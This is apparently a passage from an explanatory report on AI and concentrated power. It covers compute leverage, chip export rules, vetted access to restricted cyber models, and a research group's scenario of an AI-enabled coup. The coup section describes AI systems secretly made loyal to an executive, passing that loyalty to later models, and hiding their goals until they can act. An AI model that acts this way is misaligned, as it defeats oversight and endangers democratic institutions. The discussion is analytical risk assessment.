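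However, researchers need experiments as well as ideas. Experiments and abandoned models already take up most of the research compute at some developers, by Ostrovsky's estimates, so a company with a million AI researchers might have most of them waiting for chips. This shortage would make compute more valuable without necessarily raising a above 1. A company with four times as many chips can run four times as many experiments, but it will make less than four times as much progress if many of those experiments overlap or good ideas become harder to find.

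Recent figures on compute are mixed evidence on whether a is above 1. OpenAI's computing power grew faster than the world's in 2025, as would happen if it were. But Anthropic had less computing power than OpenAI, and Anthropic's spending has been growing faster. SpaceX rents a whole data centre to Anthropic, so having the chips did not guarantee the best use for them. Investors' money complicates all these comparisons. Amazon's $50 billion investment reflects its hopes for OpenAI's future, so it is weak evidence of how much OpenAI can earn from the chips it already uses.

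### State leverage

A government can exploit other countries' dependence on compute without owning much compute itself. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this the chokepoint effect, in which whoever controls a hub in a network can cut others off from it. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international payments. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions, leaving them without a comparable service.

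A government can use a supply-chain hub to gain power over others only if nearly everyone uses the hub, the government has legal authority over it, and the target can't quickly find a substitute. The AI supply chain has several such hubs, but no country has them all, since TSMC is in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands. So the US gets more leverage when allied governments help, as the Dutch government did by restricting repairs to chipmaking machines in China.

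Governments can act faster by cutting off a model that runs on a company's own machines than by restricting chips. A country that loses access to new chips can keep using its old ones, but a hosted model can stop working the same day. Anthropic decided who could use Mythos 5 until the US government shut it off in June 2026, which showed that Anthropic also needed the government's permission to provide the model.

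Countries that fear being cut off have a strong reason to build substitutes. Korinek and Vipra report that China's latest state-backed chip fund was worth $47.5 billion in 2024. The EU had allocated €43 billion to its own chip strategy, and even the US, which has the most leverage, had set aside more than $50 billion for domestic research and manufacturing. Smuggling also undermines controls. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have far more usable high-bandwidth memory than Huawei in 2028, so US leverage over Chinese chipmaking will probably weaken over years rather than months.

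Denying a country compute is also easier than getting it to change its policies. Export controls have held back Huawei's chips, for example, but slowing a rival down is a much smaller achievement.

### Replacing the people rulers need

In an April 2025 report, the research group Forethought raised a more extreme possibility, that a handful of people, or even one person, could use AI to stage a coup. It considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies most likely to attempt one, and thinks a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Its scenario assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, which was far beyond what existed at the time.

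The risk would then rise if AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials obeyed one leader, or were secretly loyal to somebody who had tampered with their training. It would also rise if a few people had sole use of AI abilities that nobody else could match.

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them might refuse. Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups. Mature democracies rarely have them, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

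Suppose an army replaces some of its soldiers with robots during a tense stand-off with a foreign power. It seems reasonable that the robots should obey the head of state, who is the commander-in-chief, and they should also follow the law. But the army is in a hurry, and nobody decides what the robots should do when the two conflict. Years later, the head of state orders them to surround the parliament and insists that the order is legal. Human soldiers might hesitate or go home, but robots trained to carry out orders might obey without hesitating.

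Automating part of the army could be enough for a coup. In past coups, a few battalions have sufficed when they could stop other forces from intervening.

Replacing people with AI would also help the new rulers stay in power. Strikes and civil disobedience work because a state needs the people who take part in them. If AI systems can do those people's jobs, the rulers can ignore the protests and eventually replace the human allies who helped in the coup. A government that raises most of its money by taxing AI companies might have less reason to keep citizens prosperous, as has happened in some countries that rely on revenue from natural resources.

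Hidden loyalties would let somebody outside the chain of command do the same. A chief executive could order the AI systems that do the company's research to make its next models secretly loyal to the chief executive. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which might eventually run military equipment. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025, though, building a secret loyalty into a prominent model would have taken a lot of technical work, and somebody would probably have noticed. Replacing human researchers with AI would remove many of the people who might notice.

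### Exclusive access

If everybody had equally capable AI, different groups could keep one another in check. Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways.

The number of leading AI projects may fall if rising costs force companies out, faster research lets one company get far ahead, or a government merges several projects to keep their work secure. A leader could then extend its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying to restrict its competitors, or even sabotaging them.

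Access may also narrow inside the leading project. A company that considers a model's ability dangerous will probably withhold it from the public, and perhaps later from most of its own staff. A chief executive or head of state could demand an exemption, citing productivity or national security. Hundreds of employees currently need the best models for their research, but they would lose that reason for access if AI took over the research.

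Compute determines how much a person with exclusive access could do. Forethought estimates that AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system by 2030, if such systems were then as efficient as a human brain. One person in control of them could put more work into strategy, hacking and weapons design than the whole world does today. An elected leader might use them to find loopholes in the constitution, run targeted propaganda and choose which opponents to prosecute. A plotter who could hack better than everybody else might disable some of an army's autonomous weapons and take over the rest. If AI research were moving very fast, a head start of a few months could be enough.

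Vetting protects against some dangers but contributes to this one. Forethought predicted that developers would probably keep advanced hacking abilities from the public for safety reasons, and a year later Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview. A sensible security decision can therefore help create exclusive access. The danger depends on how large the group with access is and whether its members can check one another. One executive with a better model than anyone else would be much more dangerous than a few hundred companies and agencies with the same model.

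### Rival projects, physical force and institutions

Several companies now make AI models of similar quality, so a plotter at one of them would face opponents equipped by the others. Forethought agrees that the risk is much higher with a single dominant project, but argues that company leaders or senior officials could still abuse their positions with several. A government might also take control of more than one company. Competition seems to offer real protection for now, but it would offer less if AI research made early leads grow, so this disagreement depends partly on the value of a.

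A takeover also needs physical force at some point, which software alone can't supply. Forethought describes four ways a plotter could use military AI. Three of them (giving orders to loyal systems, using hidden loyalties, and hacking) require an army that has already deployed autonomous weapons widely. In the fourth, a plotter secretly builds a new force with AI-run factories. This looks like the hardest to carry out, because analysts already study data centres by satellite and a factory complex large enough to arm a coup would be difficult to hide.

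Forethought replies that a power grab need not start with weapons. Leaders have often dismantled democracies from the inside, and better advice, surveillance and propaganda would help future leaders do the same. This route is more plausible in the near term because it needs no robot army. It still needs judges, officials and police to cooperate, unless AI has already taken over their work.

Institutions can resist too. Armies test the equipment they buy, courts can block illegal orders, and legislatures can investigate AI companies. Forethought worries that these checks would fail when they were most needed. A war could lead to rushed deployment, and inspectors might have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting. In April 2025, developers also had no duty to publicly disclose what their internal models could do. Forethought still believes that safeguards could reduce the risk to a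 very low level if work on them started early enough.

### The argument over Mythos

Mythos Preview revived this debate in April 2026 because a strong hacking model might let a small group of plotters disrupt communications or other infrastructure at a decisive moment without recruiting a team of expert hackers. Some people who worry about coups also objected that a private company was choosing which organisations could use the model to defend themselves.

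Others saw the restricted release as a protection. Anthropic's partners run some of the systems that a plotter would want to attack, and early access gave them time to fix flaws before other groups had similar tools. In an April memo reported by Axios, however, the OpenAI executive Denise Dresser accused Anthropic of building its story on "fear, restriction" and control by an elite. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers, so it had a reason to describe the restrictions this way.

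Restricting models of this class leaves fewer possible attackers but gives approved users a bigger advantage over everyone else. Once other AI companies have such models, as Anthropic expects, more groups will be able to cause disruption, but none will have that ability to itself. A government that fears both disruption and exclusive control has to decide how widely to allow access, and neither the narrowest nor the widest access is clearly safest.

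Mythos is weak evidence for the full coup scenario. Hacking is only one of the abilities in Forethought's threat model, and in 2025 Forethought judged that hacking alone would not enable a coup, because military systems depended too much on people and autonomous ones were too rare. Anthropic also shared the model with well over a hundred organisations, so no small group had exclusive access. The episode is better evidence that a company will restrict a powerful model on security grounds, and that a government will step in when it disagrees with the company about who should get access.

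### Which mechanisms have been observed?

Companies and governments already use supply terms and chokepoints to exert power over others. Windsurf lost most of its supply of Claude within a week, start-ups have waited behind larger customers, and the US government has slowed Huawei's chipmaking and shut off an American model. This power depends on the lack of a substitute, so it can be severe but temporary.

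Developers keep reinvesting in compute and using it to build better models, but nobody has shown that large developers gain proportionally more from this than small ones.

Access to a powerful hacking model is now restricted, but an AI-enabled coup is still hypothetical. The kind Forethought describes would also require a much smaller group of users and, in most versions, AI systems to replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to take part.

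## Who decides which buyers and countries get AI chips?

When AI chips are in short supply, Nvidia first chooses which orders to fill. If the buyer is abroad, the US Commerce Department may then have to approve the sale. Companies that can't buy chips can try to rent them from a cloud company, but since November 2026 US export rules have limited which customers many foreign data centres can serve.

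### Nvidia's choice of customers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company did its best to allocate chips fairly and avoided sending them to customers whose data centres weren't ready. Avoiding idle chips makes sense in a shortage, but it favours companies that already have buildings and electricity. Nvidia doesn't publish its order book, so outsiders can't check how closely it follows this policy.

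More is public about Nvidia's ties to the cloud company CoreWeave, in which it owns shares. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy, until April 2032, any computing capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell to other customers, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. That guarantee makes it safer to lend to CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to buy Nvidia's chips. In February 2025 CoreWeave was the first cloud company to make Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems generally available.

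Some people in the industry allege that Nvidia favoured CoreWeave with scarce chips because Google and Amazon design competing chips and CoreWeave doesn't. That motive is plausible, but CoreWeave also installs hardware unusually fast, so it might have been near the front of the queue anyway under the policy Huang described.

Jonathan Ross, then head of the rival chip company Groq, told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that customers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it found out they were talking to a competitor. Ross had a competing product to sell, and he was describing customers' fears, which are weaker evidence than an actual delayed order would be.

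Some US politicians want the law to put American buyers first. The GAIN AI Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to US customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Congress left it out of the annual defence act in December 2025. A month later, the Commerce Department made a similar priority for US buyers a condition of selling some chips to China.

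### An export licence, step by step

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues US export licences for chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out how a company can apply to sell China the Nvidia H200 (a version of the H100 with more memory) and chips of similar or lower performance.

1. **The exporter checks whether the chip is controlled.** BIS scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of calculations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, so it scores about 15,800. A score of 4,800 is enough to bring a chip under control. For China, BIS considers applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory is also below a speed limit. It normally refuses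 anything faster.
2. **The exporter applies.** It gives BIS the chip's specifications, the number already shipped to US customers, and a description of the physical security at the buyer's site.
3. **The exporter certifies that US customers won't lose out.** The sale must not delay any US order or divert factory capacity from chips for US users. China's total must also stay within half of what US customers have received of the same chip, measured by computing power. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send China at most 500,000.
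4. **The exporter reports on the users.** It confirms that the chips aren't for military use and explains how the buyer will screen its own customers. It also lists anyone who will use the chips remotely from China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent company is based there.
5. **An independent laboratory tests a sample.** The lab must have its headquarters in the US, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale.
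6. **BIS and other agencies decide.** They can refuse an application that meets every condition.

The buyer must also meet conditions afterwards. For example, if it rents out the chips, it needs BIS's approval to share the weights of models trained on them with anyone not disclosed in the licence application.

BIS expected the change to bring in only about 100 more applications a year, so each decision could matter a lot. Nvidia also has a say before BIS does, because a Chinese company can't get a licence for Nvidia's chips unless a seller applies for one.

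Chinese companies can't avoid these rules by buying through a subsidiary abroad. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for such sales outside China.

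### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, the US government tried to extend chip licensing to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups. The table converts the rule's limits into H100s.

| Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|
| The US and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the UK | Usually no licence, if the buyer certified that it would follow the rules |
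| Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Malaysia | About 50,000 H100s per country in total from 2025 to 2027, with extra for approved companies |
| China, Russia, Iran and others under US arms embargoes, plus Macau | Almost always refused |

The cap for most countries was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. BIS could double it for a country whose government promised to protect the chips. A buyer could also get up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, but only directly from the exporter, so small companies that bought through a distributor couldn't use this exception.

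Companies that wanted many more chips could apply to become validated end users. This vetted-partner regime had two kinds of approval.

Companies based in the US or the 18 allied countries could apply for universal status, a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Companies with this status could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the US.

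Companies from most other countries could apply only for national status, which came with a fixed limit for each country where they operated. The limit started at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these amounts to keep each company's computing power in a country about a year behind what the most advanced models would need.

### How the rule favoured large US cloud companies

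In a hypothetical case, a US hyperscaler and a Malaysian cloud company both want to expand in Malaysia at the end of 2025. The hyperscaler owns 2.4 million H100-equivalents, about 12% of the total that companies had bought worldwide by then, and the Malaysian company owns 20,000.

| | US hyperscaler with universal status | Malaysian company with national status | Malaysian company without approval |
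|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in Malaysia | 168,000 (7% of its total) | About 100,000 | A share of the country's 50,000, plus small orders |
| Limit in all countries outside the allied group | 600,000 (25% of its total) | About 100,000 per country | A share of each country's cap, plus small orders |
| Does the limit grow with the company? | Yes | No, it follows a fixed timetable | No |

With national status, the Malaysian company could grow to five times its size before reaching the limit. Its bigger problem would be getting approved. Until it was, it would compete with other Malaysian buyers for the 50,000 chips, and once those were gone, BIS would refuse further licences. The hyperscaler needed approval too, but a single approval covered most of the world. A Malaysian company couldn't apply for that kind of approval, however good its security.

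*The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt US data centre about $178 million over its lifetime. The estimate mainly concerns delays in getting electricity, but a data centre waiting for a chip licence also loses revenue.

The rule did restrict the hyperscalers. None of them could put 10% of its computing power in India, or most of it outside the US. But the rule still left them much more room than it left most of their potential local competitors.

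### Arguments for and against the rule

BIS argued that Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in other countries to buy controlled chips, so requiring licenses only for the riskiest destinations left an obvious loophole. It also worried that model weights would be stolen, because one stolen copy can spread anywhere. Keeping the largest groups of chips in trusted countries and secure buildings would reduce both risks. Other countries could still train models somewhat behind the frontier, and the rule added no new limits on using advanced models through a paid interface.

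The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* defends the rule on more commercial grounds. It argues that validated status kept American and allied companies the preferred builders of data centres and gave other countries a reason to move away from Chinese technology. The advantage for US companies was therefore part of the rule's appeal to some supporters.

The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) criticized the framework for creating a two-tiered order in which a small group of countries would dominate the rest, and predicted that it would probably fail. According to Lawfare, other critics feared that the framework would push China to become self-reliant sooner.

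SemiAnalysis's estimate of the scale of chip smuggling into China supports the case for wider controls, but it doesn't show that country caps would have solved the problem. Where a company is headquartered is also a crude guide to its security, since a careful Indian operator might protect its chips better than a careless one in an allied country.

The caps were never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. It promised something "much simpler", according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. But the rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, leaving companies unsure which parts still mattered.

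### The rules in force in late 2026

BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and brought in new controls the same day. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule also restored earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries. It has no worldwide country caps and no universal status.

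However, the rule exempts buyers headquartered in the US from the licence requirement in those five countries, as long as the exporter reports the sale. So Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a chip licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. This exemption favours US companies even more clearly than the Diffusion Rule did, because a Japanese or French cloud company could have sought universal status under that rule but doesn't qualify for the exemption.

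The exemption has a security rationale, because US authorities can investigate and punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. But the advantage goes to every company with a US headquarters, whatever its security record. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still change the details.

The new rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for exporting the weights of the largest closed models. The government can still restrict models in other ways, as it did with Mythos 5 in June.

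BIS wrote the November rule with the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" both bodies. A company that wants to influence US chip policy may therefore need to persuade the White House as well as BIS, which issues the licences.

### Checks on cloud customers

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could legally rent one in another country, sending only its data across the border. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to BIS's 2009 advice, confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet wasn't an export.

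The November rule closes much of this gap by controlling sales to the data centre. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. That is about 760 H100s, which would have cost about $26 million at launch. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked data centres.

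Data centres already above the limit that want to keep serving these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they risk losing access to future exports, so they have a strong reason to find out who owns each large customer. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power that serves restricted customers separate from the rest.

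In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report some large AI training runs. It had not finalized the proposal by the end of 2025. The later Diffusion Rule took a lighter approach, giving cloud companies a new warning sign to look for when customers trained advanced models, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) notes.

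Identity checks make it harder to hide behind a shell company, but they also give cloud companies more information about their customers, some of whom compete with them. Checking who owns a customer takes little information, so regulators could require it without letting cloud companies inspect their customers' work.

### Deals with governments and chosen exporters

After dropping the Diffusion Rule's caps, the Trump administration relied more on individual agreements, particularly with the Gulf states. In May 2025, the US and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

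Each company's allowance is nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents, more than the Diffusion Rule's standard cap for a country. Gulf buyers generally still need licences under the November 2026 rule, so these agreements depend on continued US approval.

A negotiated deal can include security terms suited to a particular site, but a smaller country with less money to invest or less diplomatic influence may struggle to negotiate one. Steptoe warned in 2025 that deals between governments could fragment export controls and make it easier for chips to reach China.

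The American AI Exports Program lets the US government choose which exporters to support. President Trump created it by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models and applications, and the Commerce Department selects some packages for priority help, such as government loans and diplomatic support. The selected companies must still comply with export controls, so the programme doesn't replace the licensing system.

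In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (June 2026), Winter-Levy and Tawil urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft rather than approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If public support goes mainly to such deals, it will do little to spread American technology but could still help the selected companies compete with rivals. The package format may also favour large companies, because a start-up that makes only one part has to find partners for the rest.

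### A compute coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies build AI infrastructure together, so that the US doesn't have to do it alone or depend on Gulf autocracies. These countries would speed up approval of one another's investments and cooperate on supply chains, such as critical minerals. They would do joint safety research and agree on common rules for transparency and for reporting AI incidents.

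In a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, speed matters most. A one-year delay costs a US data centre about $550 million, more than the $441 million it would lose if electricity prices doubled. A large project takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the US and 42 in Germany. These results are part of the case for slower countries to fix their permits and grid connections before spending public money on subsidies.

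The Gulf's speed comes with risks. The UAE ranks first in the model's basic scenario, which leaves out the recent war between the US and Iran. Iran's military has threatened OpenAI's planned data centre there, and by one estimate, war insurance in the Gulf costs 19 times as much as before. If the war delayed construction by a year and raised other costs, the UAE would fall to sixth place.

The paper also argues that hosting data centres brings political power, because a host government can tax them, regulate them and control who has access. It compares a group of countries with a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states, because a credible threat to take even a few per cent of supply offline could hurt others.

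The main objection to a coalition is that countries outside it would still depend on its members for computing power, and somebody would have to decide which countries counted as democracies. India, for example, is one of the ten countries in the model, but the Diffusion Rule left it out of the allied group.

Hosting more data centres would not give members' own companies control of the chips either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that a Microsoft data centre in Kenya would remain largely foreign-operated. The coalition could still make it harder for any single government to cut off all the others, if several governments hosted large amounts of computing power. A start-up would benefit only if members also made sure some of the capacity was available to new customers.

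### China's draft controls

China is considering its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on machines overseas, but not to let foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a paid interface.

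The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry presented the controls partly as a way to prevent misuse, and said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The list isn't final, but companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

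Many countries that struggle to get American technology could turn to Chinese open-weight models, and the models already published will stay available. But if China restricted future releases, those countries could need Beijing's approval for the best Chinese models as well as Washington's for the chips to run them.

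## How do AI companies choose who may use their restricted models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly consider how much harm an attack on an applicant's systems could do, and whether they can trust the applicant with a model that also helps hackers. They set the rules themselves, although the US government has had a growing say since June 2026.

All three give the same basic reason for restricting access. A model that finds software flaws can help people repair or exploit them. If defenders get the model before attackers have anything similar, they can repair many of the flaws first.

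### The case for differential access

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, named this strategy "differential access". It argued that developers often withheld a dangerous ability from everyone without asking whether defenders could use it safely. Attackers might still get the ability by stealing a model, building their own or using an open-weight model almost as capable as the leading ones. Defenders would then be unprepared for attacks that used it.

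Under the institute's proposal, restrictions tighten as a model's hacking abilities grow. A developer would promote a weak model to as many defenders as possible, screen the users of a stronger one, and give the most dangerous only to a select few. It would choose defenders by how much others depend on them and how well they can protect and use the model. A national phone company with a large security team would meet both criteria. Patients depend heavily on a rural hospital, but it may have nobody who can act on the model's findings, so it would probably have to wait or get help from an organisation with access.

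That is a sensible way to limit risk. It also puts large, well-staffed organisations first, even if nobody means to favour them.

The head start works only if defenders fix flaws quickly, approved users don't let the model leak, and attackers don't already have something as good. Leaks get harder to prevent as the number of users grows, which is why so many of the companies' rules are about passwords and staff accounts.

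Vetting assumes that attackers can't get comparable models elsewhere, which is doubtful for some of them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments expect China to have comparable models within slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already. Vetting can do little about a government with its own model, but it can do more about criminal gangs, which mostly have to use models that are on sale or free to download.

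### Project Glasswing's partners

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with eleven partners. They were three companies with large cloud businesses (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware companies (Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco and Apple), two security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

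Anthropic described the partners as responsible for infrastructure that billions of people depend on. Many organisations that didn't get the model could describe themselves the same way.

Anthropic's selection criteria were clearer in June, when the company added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. A power company that supplied every home in Germany would serve fewer than 100 million people, but a company whose software ran power stations in many countries could affect more than that. The measure therefore favours suppliers over the organisations that use their products. This makes some sense, because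 one fix by a supplier can protect thousands of customers.

Anthropic also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing had reached one in a thousand by June.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

By 22 May, Anthropic and its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic did not say how many in total the partners had fixed in their own software, but some clearly fixed flaws quickly. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

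Anthropic publishes much better data on open-source software, which it scans itself. Outside security firms check many of the findings before Anthropic reports them to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. By 22 May, the maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Most maintainers hadn't had much time, since Anthropic normally allows 90 days before it publishes a flaw. But some were already so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down.

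By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about 12%. It had counted 97 patches in May, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). Maintainers had fixed another 532 flaws in 164 days, just over three a day. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, but Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months of June.

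The real backlog may be smaller than it appears. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the total fell in November after the company found many duplicates. The figures also cover Claude models other than Mythos. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic doesn't count installations.

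The assumption that defenders patch quickly seems reasonable for companies repairing their own code, but not for much open-source software. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could change their own code without waiting for a volunteer maintainer. For them, staff and the authority to make changes may matter more than having the best model.

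R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* draws the stronger conclusion that finding and patching bugs is still the way to beat attackers, and that there are better ways to support this work than tiered access. The backlog means that the head start has protected less software than one might expect from the number of discoveries, but also that a sudden general release would give attackers thousands of unrepaired flaws to look for.

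Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute support the claim that Mythos Preview is dangerous. Anthropic reports that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks. Success in a simulation doesn't establish how the model would perform against a real company's defences. The tests also didn't measure whether early access makes defenders safer, which is the claim Glasswing depends on.

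### Current terms for Claude Mythos 5.2

Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms of the three tiers that security teams can apply for.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
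| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. The upper tiers also require devices that the organisation controls and background checks on staff. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

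Security firms that want Red Team Access must prove their experience. An established firm can show an industry accreditation, full membership of an international association of security teams, or recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A good two-person company could meet these conditions, but not in its first year, however skilled its founders were.

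Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. This helps someone who forgot a document, but it helps less if Anthropic misjudged the applicant, because Anthropic also decides the second application. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Approval normally covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A security firm must get separate approval for each service it offers to customers, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

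Besides its cyber programme, Anthropic has a similar programme for the life sciences, and business customers can run Mythos scans through its Claude Security product. Mythos costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as the public Fable 5.2 and 68% less than Mythos Preview in April, so price is a smaller barrier than it was. At the end of November, US public-sector security teams also gained access to the model on Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

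### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI let people apply from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers for users who proved more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Trusted Access sets the rules for who can use OpenAI's models and how, while Daybreak is the company's wider cybersecurity initiative.

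Individuals and organisations can both apply to OpenAI for trusted cyber access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals go through a government ID check and, since September, have had to log in with a physical security key. OpenAI may ask organisations about their security skills, the work they want to do and the account they will use. It weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion gives OpenAI wide discretion, and a company that protects only itself could do badly on it.

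In mid-2026 OpenAI offered three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards, which was enough for reviewing code and writing patches. Approved defenders got the same model with fewer blocks on work such as analysing malware. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for authorised attacks. In August OpenAI reorganised the approved levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (Morris, *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*). Blue adjusts the safeguards on a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Red includes the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber.

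Buying more from OpenAI doesn't guarantee access to the specialised models. If the model blocks a clearly defensive request, approved users can challenge the refusal by sending the details to OpenAI's support staff. OpenAI describes no equivalent route for rejected applicants. Its contract terms allow it to add new requirements for access, and most customers must cover its costs if a third party brings a claim over their misuse of the approved accounts.

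A security company that wants to build the restricted models into a product needs to join OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, because ordinary approval doesn't allow this. OpenAI announced partnerships with 16 major cybersecurity vendors in August, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. Others can register their interest, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't guarantee a place or a timetable.

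### Google's early release of Gemini 4 Carbon

Google's initial approach was closer to Anthropic's. In July 2026 it restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised model, to governments and selected partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published no selection criteria.

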